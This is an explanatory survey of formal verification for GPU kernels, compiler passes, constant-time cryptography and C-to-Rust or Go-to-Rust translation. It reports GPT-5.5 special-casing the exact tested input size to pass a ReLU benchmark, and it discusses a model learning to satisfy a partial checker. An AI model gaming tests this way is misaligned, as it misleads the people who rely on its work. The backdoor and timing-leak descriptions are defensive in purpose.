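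Language models use a function called softmax to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Writing exp(x) for eˣ, the weight for each input x is exp(x) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the inputs. For the inputs 0 and ln 3, the exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. A simple GPU kernel can use one thread per input:

1. Thread 0 writes exp(x₀) to cell 0 of shared memory, and thread 1 writes exp(x₁) to cell 1.
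2. Both threads wait at a barrier.
3. Each thread reads both cells, adds them and divides its own exponential by the sum.

Without the barrier, thread 0 might read cell 1 before thread 1 writes to it. If the cell still contains 0, thread 0 gets a sum of 1 and returns 1 instead of 1/4. This is a *data race*, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first.

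A data race may never show up on the machine that runs the tests. Driscoll and colleagues point to a widely cited GPU programming tutorial whose three fastest routines for adding up numbers leave out some barriers. The routines relied on the threads in each *warp*, a group of 32, staying in step. NVIDIA later withdrew support for this style of programming, so code that had worked for years now contains data races.

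### Wrong code that passes the tests

In each of KernelBench's 250 problems, a language model is given a program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a GPU kernel that does the same thing faster. One problem is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The standard tests draw every input from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing.

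*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.5's solution to this problem. The code returns the input unchanged if it measures 4,096 by 393,216, the exact size used in the test, and runs a real GPU kernel for ReLU on any other size. It passed the tests and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the test inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a GPU kernel that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Even the new tests had gaps. Among 453 GPU kernels that passed them and beat PyTorch, a review of the source code found four more that exploited the tests. (GPT-5.5's average speed also fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, but mostly because the new comparison let PyTorch use a faster hardware setting.)

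Better tests catch many mistakes. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical language-model mistakes in nine GPU kernels. All nine passed tests at a single fixed size but failed random tests with more varied inputs and stricter tolerances, which 15 correct kernels passed. But random sizes would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut, which is active at only one size.

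### Volta: one order of execution stands for all

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which they call the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It compares a simple reference kernel with an optimised one. Both must be in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents. Volta runs each kernel *symbolically*, with symbols such as x₀ and x₁ in place of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in terms of the inputs.

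Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. It tracks which threads have used each memory cell since they last synchronised. In the softmax program without a barrier, thread 0 reads cell 1 and then thread 1 writes to it, so Volta reports a race. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock.

A real GPU could run the threads in many other orders. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and real blocks have hundreds of threads. Volta can ignore the other orders because of a property called *confluence*. If two threads are each ready to take a step, and the steps use different memory cells or only read the same cell, the state after both steps is the same whichever goes first. Swapping neighbouring steps can turn any order into any other, so every order leads to the same formulas. A swap can change the result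 only when the two steps race, and Volta reports those races. Driscoll and colleagues checked the confluence proof in the proof assistant Agda.

### Proving two versions of softmax equal

Simple softmax has a practical problem, which is that exp(1000) is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, therefore uses an "online" version. It reads the inputs one at a time and keeps the largest input so far, m, and a running sum, d. For each new input x, it updates them as follows:

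new m = max(m, x)

new d = d · exp(m − new m) + exp(x − new m)

At the end, the weight for each x is exp(x − m) / d. For the inputs 0 and ln 3, the steps are:

| | m | d |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −∞ | 0 |
| After reading 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| After reading ln 3 | ln 3 | 1 · 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 |

The weights are (1/3) / (4/3) = 1/4 and 1 / (4/3) = 3/4, as before.

Volta has to prove this for all inputs. Let M be the larger of x₀ and x₁. The two formulas for the first weight are

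exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M))

One can compare two fractions by multiplying each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. Here both products equal exp(2x₀ − M) + exp(x₀ + x₁ − M), so the weights are equal. This holds for any M, so the proof doesn't depend on which input is larger.

In general, Volta has to check whether the difference between two such products is zero for every input. It writes the difference as a sum of terms p · exp(h), where p and h are polynomials in the inputs, and merges terms with the same h. Driscoll and colleagues prove that the sum is always zero only if every remaining p is zero, so Volta only has to see whether the terms cancel. For a single input x, the idea is to divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As x grows, the other terms approach 0, so the polynomial in front of that exponential must also approach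 0, which is only possible if it is 0. That term drops out, and the same argument applies to the rest.

The theorem doesn't cover exponentials inside exponentials, or functions such as max. Volta simplifies these where it can, but may fail to prove that two equal formulas are equal. Its specialised procedure still did much better than the SMT solver Z3 on three optimised versions of attention, the part of a language model that uses softmax. Z3 couldn't prove even one output number equal to the reference. With the rule exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y) added, it ran for more than five minutes and still failed. Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first number and typically 0.09 seconds for each of the others.

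### What Volta accepts and what it has checked

Volta requires the number of threads and the size of every array to be known in advance, and no branch or memory address may depend on the input values. It can then run each loop to the end, so it doesn't need loop invariants, but each proof covers only one set of sizes. Driscoll and colleagues argue that fast GPU kernels for machine learning usually meet these conditions because developers tune them for fixed sizes. Sorting routines violate them because they compare elements to decide which to swap. Volta also doesn't support square roots or the asynchronous operations that some of the fastest GPU kernels use.

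Volta took less than three minutes for each proof in the evaluation. In 46 seconds, it proved a simple version of a convolution, an operation common in image processing, equivalent to one that a language model had sped up over 13 rounds to 180% of PyTorch's speed. It also proved equivalence for three matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in 42 to 53 seconds each. It rejected the tutorial's three routines with races. In five GPU kernels from open-source projects, Volta found known races in the versions before the developers' fixes and no races in the fixed versions.

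Driscoll and colleagues also noticed that a GPU may allow reads past the end of an array in shared memory. In their example, 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements, and the program ignores the 16 extra values. The program ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA's checking tool may miss such reads. Volta reports them, which is useful because they might cause errors on a future GPU.

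Volta checked only the first block of each GPU kernel and assumed that the others behave alike, which leaves a large gap in these results. Each of Claude Code's matrix multiplications has 16,384 blocks, because it fills a 4,096 by 4,096 table in tiles of 32 by 32. The convolution has 302,500 positions, which don't divide evenly into tiles of 128, so the last tile has only 36 positions to fill. Programmers often make mistakes with partial tiles, and the first block doesn't handle this one.

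This gap is serious for code from a language model, because a model trained to pass this check could learn to compute the first block properly and skip the rest, much as GPT-5.5 skipped ReLU at the tested size. Volta could check every block separately. At 42 seconds each, 16,384 blocks would take about eight days on one processor core, or an hour and a half on the 128-core machine from the evaluation if it had enough memory. That is practical for a widely used GPU kernel, though Driscoll and colleagues warn that the computation could become prohibitive for very large models.

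### LARK: a Lean proof for all blocks

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) take a PyTorch program as the reference and aim to prove a theorem in Lean that covers all the blocks. Before seeing any kernel, they fix a model of the GPU that defines its registers, its memories and the effect of every supported instruction. They tested each instruction's definition against real GPUs on random numbers and found that one definition gave eˣ for an instruction that computes 2ˣ.

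A fixed program then translates the GPU kernel into Lean. To check the translation, a second program converts the Lean back to text, which must match the original byte for byte. For PTX, the first program has 1,405 lines and the second has 320, and only the second needs to be trusted.

LARK first has to prove *race freedom*, which means that between one barrier and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. For example, if thread t writes elements 4t to 4t + 3 of an array, no two threads' ranges overlap, and Lean can confirm this with simple arithmetic. LARK generates most of these proofs automatically and uses a language model for the rest. It can then treat the threads as if they ran one after another. Extending the result to every possible order relies on a theorem from 1975, which Zhang and colleagues cite but haven't proved in Lean. Volta is stronger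 on this point because Agda has checked its confluence proof.

The next stage is *segmentation*. The translated program is a long list of single instructions and jumps, with no explicit loops to use in a proof by induction. A language model rewrites it as a sequence of loops and short segments, and must prove in Lean that the rewritten program always gives the same result as the original list. For example, one matrix multiplication adds 256 products for each output, 16 at a time, so it becomes a loop of 16 rounds.

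In the last stage, the language model proves that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program computes. For the matrix multiplication, the natural invariant is that after k rounds each running total is the sum of the first 16k products. As with Trivet, the model has no control over the theorem it proves, which is generated from the task by fixed definitions.

### Results and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 single operations, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, and on five *fused* operations, which each combine several steps. They used PTX, CUDA (NVIDIA's higher-level language), and HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA).

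| GPU kernels | Language model writing the proofs | Proved | Average input tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 315 million |
| Single operations, CUDA | GLM 5.3 | 9 of 12 | 280 million |
| Single operations, HIP | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 312 million |
| Fused operations, PTX | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 107 million |

Each PTX proof took about 8 million input tokens with GLM 5.3 and 1.7 million with Opus 5.5, and far fewer output tokens. Most of the input was the earlier conversation, which the system sends again at every turn. On PTX and CUDA, GLM 5.3's proofs cost about $73 each, many times more than Trivet's proofs about small LLVM loops. The choice of model matters a lot, since GLM 5.3 proved only one of the five fused operations. For one type of convolution, no model found a proof in any of the three languages. The theorem was true but too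 hard for the models to prove.

The PTX versions of the verified GPU kernels ran on average 5.5 times as fast as PyTorch in its standard mode, though on small inputs that took only a few microseconds. They were also 1.46 times as fast as the best vendor library on the 14 operations that had one. They were slower than NVIDIA's library at multiplying many matrices at once, where the library uses asynchronous instructions that LARK rejects. LARK also rejects some common compact number formats and operations through which blocks communicate.

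To test whether LARK lets errors through, Zhang and colleagues made 42 faulty versions of verified GPU kernels, each with one change, such as a missing barrier or a wrong loop bound. LARK rejected all 42. Lean shouldn't accept a proof of a false theorem, so this mainly tests the model of the machine. If that model had ignored barriers, a kernel with a missing barrier could have passed. In 18 of the 42 cases, the rejection rested on a language model's analysis of why the proof had failed, not on a proof that the code was wrong. In other runs, such an analysis misidentified a correct kernel as faulty three times, though a second analysis caught the error each time.

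### Ten GPU kernels from real software

Zhang and colleagues also tried LARK on ten GPU kernels from open-source software for running or training language models. LARK verified nine, but only after they had adapted the code. Many of the changes affected only the code's form, but eight of the nine kernels also had changes that could affect the result, such as reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. One kernel from the vLLM library originally expanded compressed 4-bit numbers before multiplying them, while the verified version starts from 16-bit numbers and omits the expansion. The proofs apply only to the adapted code, so someone still has to compare it with the code that runs in production.

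The tenth was a softmax from llm.c, a small open-source project for training language models. LARK found that one thread can read a cell of the output while another thread writes to it. The first thread discards the value, so the race was harmless on the tested sizes and comparing outputs would not have revealed it. LARK rejects all races, even harmless ones. After a one-line change made each thread read only the cell it was about to write, Opus 5.5 completed the proof.

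LARK does not guarantee that a GPU kernel stays within its arrays. Memory in its model has no limits, and the theorem covers only the contents of the output arrays. A kernel could therefore compute the right answer, also write outside its arrays, and still be proved equal to its reference. The stray write could do the same damage as the vector-insertion bug that arm-tv found in LLVM.

### ProofWright: memory safety before equivalence

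*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) first tries to prove a property that LARK leaves out, that no thread in a CUDA program accesses memory outside its arrays or takes part in a data race. It uses a language model to add annotations to the program, and the verifier VerCors then attempts the proof.

VerCors gives each memory location a total *permission* of 1, which the threads can share. A thread needs the full 1 to write to the location but only a fraction to read it, so if two threads hold 1/2 each, both can read and neither can write. This also means that two threads can never write to the same location at the same time. The annotations describe how the threads divide the permissions at the start and exchange them at each barrier.

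On the 100 single-operation problems in KernelBench, ProofWright proved 74 GPU kernels by Claude Sonnet 4 free of races and invalid memory accesses, in about three minutes each. For another 17, the annotations looked reasonable, but the SMT solver inside VerCors was unstable, so a small, irrelevant change could decide whether the proof succeeded. For the other nine, the language model didn't find suitable annotations. Few programs with VerCors annotations exist for a model to learn from, so Chatterjee and colleagues gave it a manual and a guide that it extended after each success, and without these it verified no GPU kernels.

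A proof of safety holds only under the conditions stated in the annotations. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a function written by GPT-4.1 that processes four numbers at a time and handles any leftovers separately. Several blocks can write the same leftover numbers, a race that neither the unit tests nor NVIDIA's race checker detected. In the published code, this happens only if the blocks have one or two threads, far fewer than programmers normally use. Annotations often fix the block size, for example at 256 threads, and at that size this function doesn't have the race. VerCors can check that callers meet the annotated conditions if it is also given the calling code.

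ProofWright proved equivalence for only 14 of 100 GPU kernels. In all 14, each thread computes one output number by itself, as in ReLU. For three others, it proved equivalence for the part that handles each number separately but not for the part that adds up the results.

These proofs also depend on a step that no tool checks. A fixed program translates the PyTorch program into Rocq, where a language model proves that an alternative formula is equivalent. The model then rewrites that formula as a VerCors annotation, and Chatterjee and colleagues compared the two by hand. In their ReLU example, the formula proved in Rocq is (x + |x|) / 2, but the printed annotation and the CUDA code both have x + |x| / 2. For x = 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3. This may be only a mistake in preparing the paper, but VerCors checks the code against the annotation, not the Rocq formula, so it could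 accept the wrong version.

### What each tool leaves to trust

| | Volta | LARK | ProofWright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | Simple GPU kernel in PTX | PyTorch program, restated in Lean and tested on random inputs | PyTorch program, translated into Rocq |
| What checks the proof | Volta's own code | Lean | Rocq and VerCors |
| Description of the GPU | Built into Volta | Lean definitions, tested against real GPUs | Built into VerCors |
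| Main gap | Only the first block checked | Writes outside the arrays | Unchecked step from Rocq to VerCors |

Volta and LARK compute with exact numbers, so neither covers the rounding of real hardware, which can make mathematically equal programs give different results.

LARK comes closest to removing the need for a person to read GPU kernels. The parts that people must trust are the same for every kernel in a given language, except for a short description of each task and the Lean version of the PyTorch program. These parts are still substantial. Adding CUDA to a system that already supported PTX took up to 39 person-days. A language model helped write the Lean version of each PyTorch program, and the main evidence that this version is correct comes from tests on random inputs.

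None of the three tools would detect that a reference program is pointless. While building KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues removed three problems whose PyTorch program returns 0 for every input. One of these programs replaces all positive numbers with 0 near the end and then restricts the result to the range from 0 to 1, which leaves only 0. A GPU kernel that skips the calculation and fills the output with zeros is equivalent to this program, and a proof would correctly confirm it. Somebody has to read the few lines of PyTorch and consider what they were meant to compute to find the mistake.

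## How can two programs proved equal still behave differently?

A proof of equivalence compares two programs as a formal model describes them. If the model leaves out rounding or running time, the programs can differ in those respects and the proof still holds.

### Rounding

Volta and LARK compute with exact numbers, but real hardware rounds. A 32-bit *floating-point* number holds only about seven significant digits. Suppose a program computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a processor that works from left to right rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000 and ends with 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Fast GPU kernels often reorder additions so that many threads can share the work. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but a proof over exact numbers puts no limit on them.

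*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead proves equality over 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fixed programs translate both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA code into Lean. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the two always agree, and if it fails, a language model can continue the proof in Lean. The researchers trust the solver's answers without checking them further.

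They chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translators could handle and gave each of two models up to five valid attempts per task.

| Tasks passed, out of 30 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 30 | 18 |
| Memory safety and no data races | 23 | 23 |
| Both, with the same GPU kernel | 22 | 11 |

The last row matters most because the equality proof is about a sequential program, which the translator produces by assuming that the CUDA code has no data races. The proof applies to the parallel code only if that assumption holds, which VerCors checks separately. Correct code can fail the safety check. VerCors rejected one correct matrix multiplication until Opus 5 added the array lengths to the annotations.

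### Negative zero and missing numbers

Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but 1 divided by +0 is +∞ and 1 divided by −0 is −∞. One of the tasks ends with ReLU, which Opus 5 first wrote as "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". When y is −0, the test is false and the code returns −0, but the reference returns +0, so the checker rejected it. Opus 5 then tried "if y ≤ 0", which matches the reference on every input, but the solver couldn't prove that they were equivalent, and only a third form passed.

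Another special value is NaN, short for "not a number", which results from operations such as 0/0. It normally spreads through later calculations, which helps programmers notice that something went wrong. CUDA's fmaxf function returns the larger of two numbers, but if one of them is NaN, it returns the other. ReLU written as fmaxf(y, 0) would therefore turn NaN into 0 and hide the earlier error.

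GPT-5.6 Terra used fmaxf to find the largest input in softmax, and the checker rejected all five attempts. For the inputs 2 and NaN, the reference's maximum is NaN, while fmaxf gives 2. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy, but it would probably not affect the final weights. Both versions divide by the sum of the exponentials of all the inputs. On ordinary hardware, the exponential of NaN is NaN, so the sum and the weights are NaN in both versions.

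The proof treats exp as an *uninterpreted function*, a symbol about which it assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. For the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the proof succeeds because both programs apply the same symbol to the same input. But the floating-point standard recommends correct rounding for exp without requiring it, so implementations can differ in the last digits. The result therefore carries over to real hardware only if both programs use the same implementation of exp. They may not if the reference runs on an ordinary processor and the new code runs on a GPU. When GPT-5.6 Terra used \_\_expf, a faster approximation, the translator gave it a different symbol and the proof correctly failed.

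Because of this strictness, Browne and colleagues' method can't prove the online version of softmax equal to the simple one, though Volta can. The online version relies on exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b), which isn't always true after rounding. Browne and colleagues' method also fixes the order of additions in a matrix multiplication, which rules out many of the changes that make GPU kernels fast. To allow such changes safely, a developer would need a proof that the two results never differ by more than a stated amount, which neither method provides.

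### Optimisations that reveal secrets

Attackers can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to use it. Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. For example, to choose between x and y according to a secret bit, they avoid "if" and compute

(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)

Here | is bitwise "or", ~ flips every bit, and the mask is all ones if the secret bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. For x = 5 (0101 in binary) and y = 3 (0011), the mask 1111 gives 0101, and the mask 0000 gives 0011. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases.

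A compiler may detect that this formula does the same thing as "if the bit is 1, return x, otherwise return y" and generate a branch. The result is the same for every input, so the change is a correct refinement, and a validator such as Alive2 should accept it.

*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) describes a case that attackers could exploit. Kyber is an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, since standardised as ML-KEM. Its reference implementation uses masks to turn each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665. At several optimisation settings, Clang versions 15 to 18 added a branch that depends on the secret bit. The assembly shown in *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal to LLVM's developers, tests the bit and skips the instruction that loads 1665 if the bit is 0. By timing decryption on his laptop, Purnal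 recovered a secret key in about ten minutes.

Such leaks are fairly common. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran the programs with different secret keys and compared which instructions ran and which memory addresses they used. Excluding leaks already in the source code, 7.5% of the 5,716 binaries had a branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had a memory address that did. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose developers had proved that its source code was free of such leaks.

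The same source code can be safe on one processor and leak on another. LLVM often replaces the masks with its "select" instruction and leaves the choice of machine instructions to the backend. On 64-bit x86, the backend may use a *conditional move*, which picks one of two values without a branch, but on RISC-V it may generate a branch. Even a conditional move can cause a leak. In the library BearSSL, LLVM used one to choose between the addresses of two values, and the compiled code then read from the chosen address, so the secret determined which memory the program accessed.

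Newer compilers tended to add more leaks, so updating a compiler can introduce leaks into code that used to be safe. Turning off optimisation reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. Schneider and colleagues didn't test whether each leak would let an attacker recover a key, and many might not. They also compared only eight runs per test, so they may have missed other leaks.

Equivalence checking for cryptographic code doesn't cover timing, which needs a separate tool. In a reply to Purnal, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes saferewrite, which uses the Z3 solver to compare compiled functions with simple reference programs. He wrote these references to be easy to read, and they are not necessarily constant-time. He checks for timing leaks separately with TIMECOP.

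### Compilers proved to preserve constant time

CompCert's correctness theorem covers a program's input and output, so it doesn't rule out these leaks either. When CompCert 3.4 compiled a comparison of two 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit processor, it compared the upper halves first and the lower halves only if the upper ones were equal. The running time could therefore reveal whether the upper halves of two secret numbers matched.

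Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, replaced such branches with conditional moves and proved a second theorem. It compares two runs of a program that have the same public inputs but different secrets. In each run, the program *leaks* the outcome of every branch condition, the address of every memory access and the address of every function it calls. The program is constant-time if both runs leak exactly the same sequence. The theorem then reads:

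if a C program never goes wrong and is constant-time, the x86 assembly that the modified CompCert produces from it is also constant-time.

A simulation proof normally follows one run of the source and one of the compiled program, but this property involves two runs of each. Barthe and colleagues still reused much of the old proof. Six of the 17 passes they covered leave the sequence of leaks unchanged, so their existing proofs needed few changes. Five others can delete leaks, for example by keeping a value in a register instead of reading it from memory again. Deleting a leak is safe as long as the decision to delete it doesn't depend on a secret.

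Researchers have proved the same property for the compiler of Jasmin, a language for cryptography. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) calls it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant time, though not all their designers aimed for it.

However, most cryptographic libraries are compiled with GCC or LLVM. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a built-in function that chooses between two values and that LLVM's optimiser must not turn into a branch. LLVM's developers were still reviewing the function in May 2026, when Arsenault commented on the code in *Add \_\_builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026).

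### Leaks that the constant-time model misses

Barthe and colleagues' theorem relies on a model that leaves out speculative execution, which attackers can exploit. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the branch is resolved. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data that the discarded instructions loaded may remain in the cache. Spectre attacks use these traces to recover secrets, even from constant-time code.

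Programmers can protect against Spectre with extra calculations that change a value only after the processor guesses wrong. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) shows that GCC 12.3 deleted these calculations at optimisation level 1 because they have no effect in a normal run. With optimisation off, GCC made another program vulnerable by storing its variables in memory. Jasmin's compiler also failed to preserve protection, because it reused the same memory for different arrays. Arranz Olmos and colleagues built a small compiler with nine passes based on Jasmin's and proved that it preserves protection against the simplest form of Spectre.

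Single instructions can also leak secrets through timing. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) points out that the time for one kind of multiplication on the ARM Cortex-M3 depends on the numbers being multiplied. The usual constant-time rule doesn't forbid multiplying secrets.

*FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these effects in one program for AES, a standard encryption method. Decrypting a block calls a multiplication function 144 times, and the function returns early if a certain secret-dependent byte is 0, which happens about once in 256 calls. The researchers modified CompCert to remove this early exit. The standard deviation of the running time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles, but statistical tests still found a leak, apparently because the function looks up secret positions in a table. To hide the positions, the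 researchers changed the source code so that each lookup touches every part of the table. Their timing analysis also found that the processor's multiplication instructions might leak.

Attackers with physical access can measure power consumption instead of time. To protect a secret bit b, a program can split it into two random-looking bits, b₀ and b₁, with b = b₀ ⊕ b₁. Neither bit alone reveals anything about b. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a C function that kept the two bits separate until GCC rearranged the formula so that the compiled code computed b₀ ⊕ b₁ directly. The function still returned the correct result, but the processor now handled b itself, so its power consumption could reveal the secret. The developers rewrote the function in assembly.

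### Running time and memory

Equivalent programs can also differ greatly in speed. Trivet proved that a loop of repeated subtractions gives the same result as a single division, n / (a\*b). If n is the largest unsigned 32-bit number and a and b are both 1, the loop runs 4,294,967,295 times. The two versions are not interchangeable in a braking system that must respond within milliseconds. Protection against timing attacks also slows programs down. In the simplest model that Ganz and colleagues used, the original AES decryption takes between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles, and the protected version always takes 200,100.

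Memory use can differ as well. One program might add up a million numbers in a loop, while another calls itself once per number and needs stack space for each unfinished call. Both return the same sum if memory is unlimited, but on a real computer the second might run out of stack and crash. Some researchers have proved resource limits separately. *Formalization of security* lists a proved analysis of worst-case running time for CompCert, and related results for CakeML and Jasmin.

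Two programs that return the same result can also leave different data in memory. A programmer might copy a key into a local array, use it and then overwrite the array with zeros. Since the array ceases to exist when the function returns, a compiler may delete the overwriting as useless. The function still returns the right result, but the key stays in memory, where another bug could expose it. The survey mentions an extension of the Jasmin compiler that clears this memory before a sensitive function returns.

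An equality proof can also miss stray writes to memory, as LARK's does. Browne and colleagues use a separate safety check that would catch them.

### Backdoors and inherited flaws

Within the limits of its model, an equivalence proof gives strong protection against hidden behaviour. If a language model rewrites a login function so that it also accepts a secret password, the solver can return that password as a counterexample.

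If the reference program has a backdoor that accepts a second password, a program proved equal to it will have the same backdoor, along with any other faults in the reference. A version without the backdoor would fail the check.

A malicious author has two other options. The first is to exploit the reference program's undefined behaviour. If the reference divides by an input without checking for 0, refinement permits the new program to do anything when that input is 0, including sending the user's files to a stranger. To rule this out, somebody has to prove that the reference never does anything undefined, as the seL4 developers did for their C code.

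The second option is to use something the model leaves out. For example, the new program could pause briefly whenever the next bit of a secret key is 1. Its output would match the reference's, but anyone who timed the pauses could work out the key.

Compilers can add backdoors as well. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide one:

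1. Change a C compiler so that it inserts a second password whenever it compiles the Unix login program.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile this version once, install it, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now looks clean, but the installed compiler still adds the second password. It also adds both changes to any new compiler that someone builds with it, so no one can find them by reading the source code.

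Translation validation can detect this attack because it compares the compiled login program with its source. The binary accepts a password that the source rejects, so the check fails, and nobody has to find the fault in the compiler. The validator must be built with a different compiler, since the compromised one could also insert code into the validator that makes it approve the altered login program.

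## Can a translation from one programming language to another be checked?

Old C code is prone to memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that these errors cause 70% of its security bugs. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that rejects most code that could cause them, so many developers want to move their C code to Rust. Translators that follow fixed rules tend to produce Rust that is hard to read or that switches off the safety checks. Language models write more natural Rust but make mistakes.

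The old program can serve as the reference program, so nobody has to write a specification to check the translation. However, a faithful translation also reproduces the old program's flaws.

### What changes between two languages

A correct translation can represent the same data differently from the original. A C function usually receives an array as a pointer and a separate length, while Rust often uses a Vec, a structure that holds a pointer, a length and a capacity. A checker therefore can't compare the two programs' memory byte by byte.

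Languages also handle errors differently. When memory runs out, C's calloc function returns a null pointer and the program can carry on, whereas Rust's vec! stops the program. A Go function returns an error alongside its result, while a Rust function usually returns one value that is either a result or an error.

Some features of one language have no direct counterpart in the other. In Go, a list can be "nil", meaning that there is no list, but Rust's list type, Vec, has no such value. In one example, the model Claude 3 translated the test "the list is not nil" as "every number in the list is non-zero". The list 5, 0, 7 passes the first test but fails the second. Go also lets a loop change the items of a list while passing the whole list to another function. Rust's compiler forbids this, so the translator has to reorganise the code.

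A proof also needs a semantics for each language. The existing semantics for C and Rust were developed separately and describe behaviour in different terms, so "this Rust program refines that C program" has no ready-made formal meaning.

### Five kinds of evidence

Papers on translation use "equivalent" and "validated" for results of very different strength. The table starts with the weakest guarantee.

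| Evidence | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's judgement | Whatever the model happens to consider | Any difference |
| Agreement on tests | The inputs in the tests | Unusual inputs, and functions without tests |
| Fuzzing that compares outputs | Many random inputs | Rare inputs, and complex ones that are hard to generate |
| Bounded model checking | All inputs up to a fixed size and number of iterations | Larger inputs and later iterations |
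| Full proof | Every permitted input | Faults in the trusted base, and anything the formal model leaves out |

This ranking orders methods by their guarantees, but a lower-ranked method can still find bugs that a higher-ranked one misses. For example, a language model reading the code may notice a case that none of the tests cover.

### Whole projects, tested one fragment at a time

The largest translations have only been through tests. Zhang, David and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, translated eight open-source Go projects into Rust. Their tool, Oxidizer, works in five steps:

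1. It runs the Go project's own tests and records the inputs and outputs of every function, including any changes to global variables.
2. It splits the project into fragments, such as single functions and type definitions, and orders them so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
3. Claude 3 Sonnet translates each fragment, following fixed rules for features that differ between the languages.
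4. Oxidizer converts the recorded values from Go to Rust and back, and checks that they survive. This step catches the mistake with nil.
5. It runs each Rust function on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If the function calls others, Oxidizer uses the original Go versions of those, so that one faulty function doesn't make another fail.

The projects ranged from 314 to 9,766 lines. On average, 98% of a project's functions compiled and 73% reproduced the recorded outputs. The second share ranged from 63% to 86%, and its average weights all projects equally, regardless of size. In the two largest projects, it was 68% and 65%. Without the fixed rules, the translation stopped early in every project.

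Some of the remaining 27% may be correct. Oxidizer counts a function without tests as a failure, and it can't compare outputs that are meant to be random. But Zhang and colleagues also found real errors, such as calls to the wrong function. For 43 of the 780 functions in the largest project, the model produced no Rust version that compiled, so the translation still calls the Go code.

### A language model as the judge

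Some of the functions that passed are wrong. *MatchFixAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Go function that counts the characters in a text, and a Rust version that counts bytes instead. The results are the same for plain English text, which is all the project's tests used. A smiling emoji is one character but takes up four bytes, so the Go function returns 1 and the Rust function returns 4.

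MatchFixAgent found this error without relying on the project's tests. It has a language model compare the two functions in six respects: control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and intended purpose. For the first two, a simple program extracts the branches and loops and traces where each variable is used. If the results for the two functions are similar enough, the tool skips the model and records a match. This shortcut can overlook a plus sign that should be a minus, so the other steps must catch such mistakes. A coding agent then writes and runs tests in both languages and tries to repair the translation if the results differ. Another agent gives the final verdict.

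Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, covering six pairs of languages. It gave a verdict on 99.2% of the function pairs, at an average cost of $1.22. Earlier methods, which mostly run the projects' tests, gave a verdict on 71.6%. Where both gave a verdict, they agreed 72.8% of the time.

Two of the researchers reviewed 145 of the disagreements and sided with MatchFixAgent in 60.7%. The share was 84.1% for Oxidizer's translations but only 12.5% for a benchmark of human-written translations, many of them from large and complex projects. MatchFixAgent was wrong in 57 of the reviewed cases:

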